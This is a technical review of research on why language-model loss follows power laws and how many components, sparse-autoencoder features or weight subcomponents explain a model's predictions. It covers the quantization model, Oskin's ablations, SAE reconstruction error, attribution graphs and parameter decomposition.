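A language model's loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters (weights) and training text. The curve is close to a power law, which means that each doubling of the model's size cuts the avoidable part of the loss by the same proportion. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that this smooth curve averages over many abrupt steps. In their model, predicting text requires a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be a fact or a procedure, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. Counting from the most common, skill k helps on a randomly chosen token with probability

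p_k = k^−(a+1) / ζ(a+1),

where a is a positive constant and ζ(a+1) is the sum of k^−(a+1) over every k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The simplest version of the model assumes that each token depends on one skill and learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount wherever the skill applies. Once n skills are learned, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to the total probability of the unlearned skills, which is about n^−a / (a ζ(a+1)). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the network's size, and the avoidable loss falls in proportion to size to the power −a.

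Suppose a = 0.1, for which ζ(1.1) is about 10.58. The most common skill then meets 9.4% of all demand. The thousand most common skills leave about 47% of demand unmet (1,000^−0.1 / 1.058), and the million most common leave about 24%. Halving the unmet demand always takes 1,024 times as many skills, because 1,024^−0.1 is one half. The thousandth skill helps on about one token in 21,000 and the millionth on one in 42 million, so a sample of 10 million tokens would probably contain no use of the millionth. Michaud and colleagues suggest that, if their hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its skills. At a = 0.1, a list of the thousand most common would omit skills that meet almost half of demand.

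### Evidence from toy data and language models

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to satisfy it. Each of the 500 subtasks was to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Even on this data, the loss fell faster with training time than the theory predicted (an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29), because rare subtasks took fewer steps to learn than expected.

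For real text they used Pythia, a family of language models that differ mainly in size. Across the six smallest of seven models, the loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. To look for the skills themselves, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and calculated the gradient for each, which describes how small changes to the weights would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate shared machinery. Many of the groups made sense, such as one consisting of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

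If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should fall with rank at a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which Michaud and colleagues consider compatible because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the toy data, the method returned a slope of about −1.1, although the true value was −1.4. The group sizes are therefore weak evidence for any particular exponent.

The assumption that skills are discrete is also doubtful. On most tokens, performance improved at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues interpret this as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills, but they call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth process might explain the data more simply. Later evidence gives discreteness some support. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*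 (2026), split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

Another simplification is to treat skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that this ignores how some skills build on others. It also objects that the groups researchers recover often do not correspond to interpretable skills. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

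Researchers still build on it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why larger models gain less when text is scarce, since repeated passes over the same text do not supply new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to argue that a more expressive architecture can learn more skills with the same number of parameters and tokens. Both papers assume that skill frequencies follow a power law, so neither is independent evidence that they do.

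### Other explanations of the same curve

The size of the tail in this model depends heavily on the exponent, and researchers disagree about its value. Some loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict every next word. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, points out that early studies fitted their curves as if loss could fall to zero, which biased the exponents. The 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues allowed for the unavoidable part and found an exponent of about 0.34 for model size. Putting the different estimates into the formula of Michaud and colleagues gives very different tails:

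| Exponent a | Where it comes from | Demand left after 1,000 skills | Demand left after 1 million skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | Loss of the Pythia models | 54% | 30% |
| 0.1 | The example above | 47% | 24% |
| 0.24 | Sizes of the gradient groups | 17% | 3% |
| 0.34 | Chinchilla | 8% | 0.8% |

The power law may also be unrelated to skill frequencies. Liu attributes it to three features of transformers. First, superposition causes interference between features, which adds a loss proportional to 1/m in a model of width m (the number of dimensions in its residual stream). Second, the layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, which adds a loss proportional to 1 divided by the number of layers. Third, softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, slows training so that the remaining loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. The number of parameters grows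 as the width squared times the depth, so if width and depth increase in proportion, the first two losses fall as the inverse cube root of the number of parameters.

That gives an exponent of 0.33, close to Chinchilla's 0.34. Liu also fitted the three terms separately to about 200 of the Chinchilla data points and obtained exponents of 0.98 for width (predicted 1), 1.2 for depth (predicted 1) and 0.30 for the amount of data (predicted 0.33). The quantization model can predict the exponent for data only if the exponent for size is already known. With 0.34 for size, it gives 0.34/1.34, or 0.25, while Chinchilla's measured value is 0.28. The two theories therefore predict the exponent for data about equally well, but only Liu's also derives the exponent for size.

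The two kinds of theory partly overlap. Shi and colleagues note that the 1/m result comes from a toy model and changes when feature frequencies follow a steep enough power law, and that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism behind it. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) likewise derives training-time exponents that, without superposition, depend on the statistics of the data. A forum post, *neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution*, uses percolation theory, the physics of how connected clusters form, to argue that a dataset may consist of either discrete clusters with power-law sizes or one dominant smooth structure. The first case leads to the quantization model and the second to an older theory based on approximating smooth functions.

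If Liu is right, the loss curve would look much the same whether a model had thousands of rare skills or billions. Rare skills surely exist, since text contains many rare facts, but the smooth fall in loss is not good evidence of how much they contribute to a model's performance.

### Splitting a logit into signed contributions

A single prediction raises a different question, which is how many components contribute to it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and treated each MLP neuron and each attention channel as a component. A channel is one of the 64 numbers that an attention head produces at each position. There are 36,864 neurons and 9,216 channels, or 46,080 components in all. The direct contribution of component u to the logit of token t is

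κ_u = a_u ⟨c_u, γ ⊙ (U_t − Ū) / ρ⟩.

Here a_u is the component's activation and c_u is its output vector. U_t is the direction the model uses to score token t, and Ū is an average subtracted from it. The symbols γ and ρ stand for the final rescaling, which multiplies each dimension by a learned factor and divides by the overall size of the stream. Angle brackets denote the dot product, so κ_u is positive when the component pushes towards the token and negative when it pushes away. Because ρ takes its actual value on the given input, the contributions add up exactly to N, the components' net contribution to the logit. The rest of the logit comes from the embeddings of the input token and its position.

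Oskin then ranked the components by contribution and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. That number depends on whether the contributions are summed with or without their signs. Suppose two components each contribute 3, a thousand contribute 0.01 each and another thousand contribute −0.01 each. With signs, the total is 6, and the two large components are enough to reach 90% of it. Without signs, the total is 26, and reaching 90% takes the two large components and 1,740 small ones. Both counts are correct, but they differ because the small contributions cancel only when the signs are included.

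In Oskin's model the difference is much larger. Over 115 predictions, the median count was 53 components with the net total and 23,971 with the absolute total. Across all the models in the study, the absolute method gives roughly 3,000 to 200,000 components per prediction, while the net method gives dozens to a few hundred. Oskin argues that the absolute counts are wrong because they include opposing contributions as part of the answer.

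The net count also has a weakness, because a sum does not show which terms cancelled which. In Oskin's model, the negative contributions add up to a median of 20 times the net, so the positive ones must add up to about 21 times the net. The 53 leading components add up to 0.9 of the net, which is only about 4% of the total positive contribution. Counting from the top of the ranking attributes the result to these components and treats the other 96% as cancelling against the negative contributions. It would be equally valid to cancel the large terms first and attribute the result to thousands of small ones.

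For the same reason, the stability of the count is weaker evidence about the tail than it appears. Oskin reports that raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increases the count by only 16% to 25%, and takes this as a sign that the tail adds almost nothing. But a running total that eventually reaches 21 times the net will pass 99% of it soon after passing 90%, whatever the rest of the tail adds. The net is also a poor divisor when it is close to zero. When Oskin applied the same method to the inputs of individual components, about a third had a net input of zero or less, for which the count is undefined.

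### Thirteen components to break a prediction and eight to make it

Arithmetic alone cannot determine which components matter, so Oskin also ran ablations. In the first experiment, Oskin removed larger and larger groups of the highest-ranked components at the position of the prediction until the model's top token changed, which took a median of 13 components. Removing random groups of the same size changed the top token at most 5% of the time, so the ranking identifies components that matter.

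That median covers only 73% of the predictions. In the other 27%, the model gave the same top token even after losing every component in the set credited with 90% of the net contribution. The remaining components compensate for losses, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 leading components, the token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of those components' contributions.

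In the second experiment, Oskin searched for a small set of components that could produce the token by itself. Oskin kept a few components at that position, set all the others there to zero and recomputed the activations of those that remained. If they did not produce the token, the search found a remaining component that had lost much of its input and restored the components that supply that input. Once the set produced the token, the search removed every component that the set did not need to produce it.

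Oskin excluded 12% of the 150 predictions because the input token alone was enough to produce them, even with every component at the position set to zero. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, using a median of eight components, or 0.017% of the model. Eight random components never reproduced the token, and the eight largest contributors did so on only 7% of the predictions. But random sets are easy to beat, because the search tests many sets against the known answer, while each random set is tested only once. A harder test would be to check whether the same search finds equally small sets for tokens the model did not predict.

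Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve models trained by other groups, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The median size of a sufficient set ranged from 2 to 16 components. Results for five of the twelve appear below with those for Oskin's own model.

| Model | 90% of absolute total | 90% of net | Removal changes the top token | Enough to produce the token | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
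| Oskin's model | 23,971 | 53 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 21,390 | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT (125M) | 3,291 | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | 63,285 | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 210,394 | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral (7B) | 194,783 | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The medians exclude predictions on which the search failed, which make up more than half of the predictions for Llama-3.2 1B. In Oskin's own model, failed searches had restored 489 components on average and still could not produce the token, so they had not simply run out of components to try. The excluded predictions may therefore be the ones that depend on a large part of the network.

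The sets are also not unique. When Oskin started the search from a random set, it usually still succeeded, but on about a fifth of the predictions where both searches worked, the two sets had no members in common. A sufficient set is therefore one way the model could produce the token, and it may not be the way the intact model does. Oskin also notes that the choice of ablation method (replacing removed components with zeros, averages or values from other inputs) changes the sufficiency results severalfold, though it makes little difference to which predictions break.

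### What the other components do

Oskin proposes that the thousands of cancelling contributions maintain the residual stream, carrying information between layers and keeping it organised. As evidence, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map to each layer to predict what the layer will add to the stream from what the stream already contains. The maps accounted for 74% of the typical layer's addition measured by length, or about 55% measured by squared length, which is the basis of the usual "variance explained".

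When Oskin replaced one layer's output with its map's prediction, the top token stayed the same on a median of 92% of predictions. Using the maps for the whole position preserved only about a quarter of the predictions. Adding real components back restored the token in many of the remaining cases. This took a median of 18 components, compared with 16 when the same search started from zeros. These results support the idea that much of the remainder is routine, but a fixed map that fits most of a layer's output can still be wrong on unusual inputs.

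The sufficiency test is also lenient, because a set passes if the right token gets the highest logit by any margin. If the intact model gives "have" a probability of 33% and its nearest rival 10%, a set that gives them 2.0% and 1.9% still passes. Oskin measured how much margin is lost with the larger sets that supply 90% of the net, which have about 57 components. Keeping only such a set at a position reduced the right token's lead over its strongest rival by a median of 10.8 logits, which divides the odds between the two tokens by about 50,000. For a random set of the same size, the median reduction was 36.2 logits.

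Reproducing the full output would also require the components that support other tokens. In the six models that Oskin checked, the runner-up token received 63% to 84% of the winning token's net push, and a typical token from the model's top fifty received 43% to 79%. Each of these tokens has its own set of leading components, numbering 26 to 48 in the four smaller models and 100 to 200 in the two larger ones.

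These experiments tested comparatively easy predictions. Oskin used only tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 30%, and found that less confident predictions depend on more components. Michaud and colleagues found that most of a model's average loss comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave them a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024. Small circuits for confident predictions are therefore weak evidence about how the model predicts the tokens where most of the loss occurs, and where rare skills are likely to matter most.

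All these counts also leave out components that affect the output only through other components. Oskin traced the inputs of each leading component back through the network, keeping the sources responsible for most of its activation, and counted 736 components per prediction, or 1.6% of the model. In the twelve outside models, the count ranged from 700 to 11,114, or 1.1% to 3.4% of their components. Larger models had higher counts but not higher percentages.

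### Other component counts

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, obtained a similarly small number with a different method. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". A circuit of about 200 MLP neurons scored nearly perfectly on both faithfulness and completeness. To measure completeness, they ablated the circuit and checked whether the model did as badly as when they ablated everything, which directly tests whether the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

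This count is for a whole task rather than a single prediction, and the task is narrow. The score is the difference between the logits of two forms of the same verb, so components that raise both equally don't affect it, including those that make the model predict a verb at all. Setting ablated neurons to their average activations also preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. About 200 neurons may be enough to select between "is" and "are", but many more could be involved in making those the likely options.

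The choice of method alone can change such counts by large factors. Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they measured neuron activations than when they measured the entries of an MLP layer's output vector. A better way of scoring importance made the circuits smaller still. Oskin's count of 53 falls to 24 if each attention head counts as one component instead of as 64 channels.

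*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that a conventional model spreads its prediction of "than" after "The cat is much bigger" over about 1,200 contributors. This is far more than Oskin's dozens and far fewer than the absolute counts, but it comes from one example, and a difference in how contributors are counted could explain much of the gap.

How people build and train a network also affects these counts and how much its contributions cancel. Oskin trained a version of the model with ReLU neurons instead of the smoother GELU, along with small changes to attention. The absolute count fell from 23,971 to 3,133, while the net count fell only from 53 to 32. This version was worse at predicting text. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found that after extra training to make their attention sparse, models tended to need fewer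 heads to account for 90% of a logit difference, whether the researchers ranked heads for each prompt or for a whole task.

### From one prediction to all of them

Even if every prediction needed only a few components, the model as a whole could still need nearly all of them. With 53 components per prediction and no overlap, 870 predictions would use every component in Oskin's model. Real predictions do overlap, but in the eleven outside models for which Oskin reports overlap, 71% to 82% of the components in the leading sets appeared in only one sampled prediction. Because most appeared only once, the samples probably missed many of the components these models use.

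Oskin's largest sample supports this. Over 1.5 million predictions, 85.9% of the model's components appeared at least once in a set supplying 90% of the net, but only 57.2% appeared at least twenty times. The difference, 28.7%, is about 13,000 components that were among the leading contributors to at least one prediction but fewer than twenty. These components belong to the rare part of the long tail. For any one of them, a sample of 115 predictions, the size used for the counts of 53 and 8, would have less than a 0.2% chance of including a prediction to which it was a leading contributor.

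## What sparse decompositions leave unexplained

The previous section counted neurons and attention channels as the parts of a network, but these may be the wrong units if features are in superposition. Researchers have therefore trained separate models to find better units, requiring that only a few be active at once. These sparse decompositions also make what remains unexplained easier to study, because researchers can calculate exactly what the new units fail to reproduce.

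### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations at one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, and rewrites each as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, it calculates

h = σ(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec h + b

e = x − x̂

The encoder in the first line gives every dictionary entry a strength, and the function σ applies the sparsity rule. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero, and its training adds a penalty for the number of entries in use. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary entries, and the second line adds up the active ones, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimize the length of the reconstruction error e.

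Since x is exactly x̂ + e, researchers can calculate the error e directly for every token. They can also run the network with x̂ in place of x to see how much worse it performs without e. They usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. This fraction covers the activations at only one place in the network, and it can be small even if nobody understands the entries.

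A dictionary entry reduces reconstruction error only on tokens where it is active, so training favours features that occur often. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites work by Templeton and colleagues in which the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food predicted whether SAEs learned a feature for it. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When a few features were common and most were rare, SAEs with 3,200 entries explained up to 71% of the variance. Two common SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the best design recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, mainly the rare ones.

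Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but with diminishing returns. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that the error falls with dictionary size as a power law plus a constant. Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. With n entries, the fraction of variance unexplained is about

0.186 + 2.708 n^−0.317.

By this formula, enlarging the dictionary from 16,384 entries to 1,048,576 reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. The unexplained share would stay above 18.6% at any size, although this figure is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries that anyone has trained. The portion above 18.6% halves each time the dictionary grows about ninefold, roughly as expected if each enlargement adds rarer features, much as larger networks add rarer skills in the quantization model.

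### Engels, Smith and Tegmark on the error

Earlier studies of SAE errors mostly measured how much the errors harm a model's predictions. Engels and colleagues examined the structure of the errors. They ran public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct.

Their main test was whether a linear formula could predict the SAE's error from the original activation, x. They reasoned that if the error is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that the SAE has not learned, each missing feature adds to the error's squared length, and a linear probe on x should estimate the total. They fitted their formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000. The probe predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. A second formula,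 which multiplies x by a matrix to predict the error vector itself, explained between 15% and 72% of that vector's variance, averaged over dimensions. SAE reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the predicted error did more than restore the lost length, since it pointed in a substantially different direction from x (a cosine similarity of about 0.5).

Engels and colleagues divide the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a linearly predictable part and a non-linear remainder. In the middle layers that they studied most closely, the non-linear part stayed at a roughly constant share of the variance as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active entries stayed the same. Only the linear part shrank, so they infer that it contains the features the SAE has not yet learned. In some other layers, the non-linear part also shrank somewhat. The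 tokens that small SAEs reconstructed badly were mostly the same ones that large SAEs reconstructed badly.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error, using errors from a single dictionary for which the two parts were about the same size. The SAE for the non-linear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are small, and the SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the non-linear part, so it evidently found some structure there.

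Both parts of the error affect what the model predicts. When the researchers replaced x with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. The non-linear part was hard to reduce. A more powerful method of choosing which entries to use cut the total error by 3% to 5% but left the non-linear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from the preceding layer's components predicted only 4% to 14% of the non-linear part.

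### What the error says about missing features

These results show that the residual is systematic, but predicting the error with a matrix does not identify the features in it. Shi and colleagues note that the predictable part may not be interpretable and that the remainder could still contain features, because the split depends only on what a linear formula can predict. They also note that an average over dimensions differs from a share of the total error, so the figure in the 2024 paper's abstract is only approximate when it puts the predictable part at about half of the error vector.

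There are several possible explanations for the part of the error that does not shrink. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggested that activations contain a dense component, spread over many directions, which a sparse sum reproduces badly. In support of this, they found that error on random Gaussian data fell very slowly with dictionary size (an exponent of −0.04, against −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small). Some features may also be curved. According to Shi and colleagues, a model that counts characters in a line of text represents the count along a curve, and an SAE covers the curve with many entries that each respond to a short stretch of it. The dictionary would then gain entries without describing anything new in the model.

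Part of the residual also comes from using one dictionary for all text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs on text from a single domain and found that they explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same Gemma 2 models. Training on one domain probably frees dictionary entries for features that are rare in text as a whole, but the dictionary then misses the features of every other domain.

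A more serious difficulty is that variance is a poor guide to importance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in work that Shi and colleagues review, constructed directions from the sensitivity of a model's outputs to its activations. For vectors representing concepts, the best combination of 16 such directions held 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers exchanged this small part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the rest of the vector. An unexplained 6% could therefore contain most of what matters for a behaviour, although the experiment did not test whether SAEs capture this part. Conversely, one SAE devoted 593 entries to a high-variance direction that had no effect on the output after the first token.

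The percentage of variance an SAE explains can be misleading. In many models, a few dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that if this direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, about 890 times the unexplained share of the total.

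The effect is much weaker in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, so Engels and colleagues had probably avoided most of the problem there. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed, then added it back. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

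### Splitting, absorption and unstable entries

Many different dictionaries can decompose the same activations, so the number of entries in a dictionary is not a count of the model's features. When researchers train a larger dictionary, several narrower entries often replace a broad one, an effect called feature splitting. For example, an entry for apostrophes might become several entries for apostrophes in different contexts.

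The narrower entries may correspond to real distinctions in the model, but SAE training can reward splitting even when there are none. Makelov and colleagues (2025) showed this with data from two clusters in 100 dimensions, where a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 entries had a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two entries. A long list of narrow entries is therefore weak evidence that the network has a long tail of narrow features.

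Absorption leaves a general dictionary entry inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose a model has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short", which is active only when the first is. A dictionary with one entry per feature uses both entries on "short", each with a strength of 1. If the "short" entry also includes the direction for words that begin with S, the general entry can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is identical, but the total strength falls from 2 to 1, so a penalty on total strength favours the second dictionary. Its general entry then represents words that begin with S, except "short".

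Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The entry for words beginning with S missed "short", and ablating the entry for "short" lowered the logit of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Ablating any other entry changed it by no more than 0.5. Averaged over a dictionary, absorption rates reached about 35%, and they rose with dictionary size. The measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand. Still, absorption shows how a decomposition can turn one general rule into a rule with a long list of exceptions, even if the network contains none of them.

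No dictionary size avoids these problems. Leask and colleagues (2025) added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and reduced its error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 entries of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of the variance in those entries using about four of its own at a time. This suggests that many entries in a large dictionary are combinations of simpler ones.

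Entries also change between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE entries by how much removing each one harmed the model. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. They trace this to the dominant direction. An SAE can reproduce that direction with one entry that points along it, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other parts cancel. A TopK rule favors neither, so the set of entries differs between runs. Removing one member of the set upsets the cancellation. This accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models where Delisle and Tan checked, so the ablation scores mostly reflected how the SAE had divided up the direction. When they removed the direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 entries recurred,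 but only 44% to 68% of the whole dictionary did.

Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) examined which entries fail to recur across runs. The stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and responded mainly to infrequent surface patterns in the text, as one would expect of a long tail. But the unstable entries from different runs lay within the same low-dimensional subspaces. This part of the tail may therefore be a real region of activation space that no single list of entries uniquely describes.

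### Attribution graphs and error nodes

An SAE describes what a network represents at one point, but not how the network gets from one representation to the next. A transcoder is a similar model that approximates the computation of an MLP layer. Each entry in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used these entries to build attribution graphs, which trace how the words of one prompt influence the model's next token.

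The transcoder's output never matches the original exactly, so the graph includes an error node for each token and layer to supply the difference. These nodes guarantee that the replacement reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is complete. The method also keeps the original attention patterns fixed, which means a graph does not explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

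Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the influence flowing into the graph's nodes that comes from entries or input tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter. It considers whole paths from input to output and gives the share of influence carried by paths that pass through no error node. Shi and colleagues report both for an 18-layer model, with 10 million entries in each type of transcoder:

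| | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path length | 3.7 steps | 2.3 steps |

By the stricter measure, 39% of the influence passes through unexplained nodes even in the better graphs. The improvement from 0.37 to 0.61 comes more from shortening the paths than from explaining each step more fully. If each step independently avoids unexplained nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of 3.7 steps avoids them entirely with probability 0.78^3.7, or 0.40, and a path of 2.3 steps with probability 0.80^2.3, or 0.60. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores, and they suggest that long chains of reasoning are difficult for this method because the small unexplained part of each step compounds.

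Researchers using attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This judgment measures something different from the replacement and completeness scores, and a graph with a low replacement score might still reveal something useful.

Other work shows that the error nodes can be essential. Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from SAE entries for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. About 100 entries accounted for most of the behaviour, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. Arora and colleagues have since found about 200 neurons sufficient for a similar task in a larger model, so much of that gap may come from the methods used to select neurons. But the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error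 nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### Interference between weights

Attribution graphs apply to one prompt at a time. To explain behavior across prompts, researchers would like to read the connections between features directly from the weights. The usual measure of a connection is the virtual weight, qᵀWp, where p is the direction of the input feature, q is the direction of the output feature and W is the weight matrix between them. When features overlap, this number also includes interference, a small contribution from every other connection in the matrix.

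Small overlaps between feature directions can add up to substantial virtual weights between unconnected features. Suppose a matrix contains 10,000 useful connections of strength 1, each joining a different pair of features, and that any two feature directions overlap by about 0.03 with a random sign. Each useful connection between two other features then contributes about 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, positive or negative, to the virtual weight of an unconnected pair. Ten thousand of these contributions typically add up to 100 times that, or 0.09. Connections that share one feature with the pair raise the typical total to about 0.1. There are almost 100 million unconnected pairs, and if their virtual weights follow a bell curve, roughly 130,000 will exceed 0.3. A genuine connection of strength 0.3 would be very hard to find among them.

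Weak connections are therefore the hardest part of a network to read from its features. This difficulty is one reason to divide the weights themselves into parts, but nobody has yet shown that doing so solves the problem. Shi and colleagues note that, as of September 2026, researchers had not tested whether such methods separate useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

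### Decomposing the weights

The simplest way to divide a weight matrix is singular value decomposition, which expresses the matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied it to attention heads and MLP layers. They found that heads named for a single function, such as the Name Mover Heads, combine several subfunctions, though some of the directions were hard to interpret. The pieces must be perpendicular to one another, so there cannot be more of them than the matrix has dimensions, but a network that computes with features in superposition may need more.

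Parameter decomposition removes that restriction and chooses the pieces by their effects on the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version for small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as

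W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Subcomponent c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out, and training keeps it small. A separate network estimates the importance g of each subcomponent at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential), and training pushes these values down so that the model needs as few subcomponents as possible.

VPD's main innovation is its test for whether a subcomponent can be removed. At each token, the method may scale a subcomponent by any number between g and 1, and the model's output should hardly change whatever combination of scales it uses. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2. Their contributions cancel, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would discard both. VPD also tests removing only one of them, which changes the logit, so it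 counts both as important. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones along with others that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible.

The finished decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and the model needed an average of 205 of those, or 2.1%, at each token. The other 98% still contributed something, since the model's loss rose when the researchers switched them off. The last column below shows how far through training, as a percentage, the original model was when it reached the same loss.

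| What remains active | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing every subcomponent with an importance of 0 increased the loss by 0.22 compared with keeping them all, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 20%. The loss was in between when these subcomponents were partly active, which suggests that many of them each reduce the loss slightly. This is one of the most direct measurements of the combined contribution of a tail of supposedly negligible parts.

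The decomposition also failed its own test when the search for damaging combinations ran longer. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical and was about 67 when they set every weight matrix to zero. The worst combination they found produced a divergence of 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Some combinations of individually unimportant parts can therefore disable the model. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, and these combinations may never occur in ordinary use, but their existence means the remainder is not always negligible.

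The any-combination rule appears to prevent splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder entries grew with dictionary size. They counted a subcomponent as in use if it was active at least once per million tokens, so the stable number provides little evidence about rules that apply less often.

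In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team reported that adversarial removal was also important for finding the parts that matter on a particular prompt. They think this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of circuits found by other methods. In the paper's conclusion, they write that parameter decomposition will probably need further improvement as researchers apply it to larger models.

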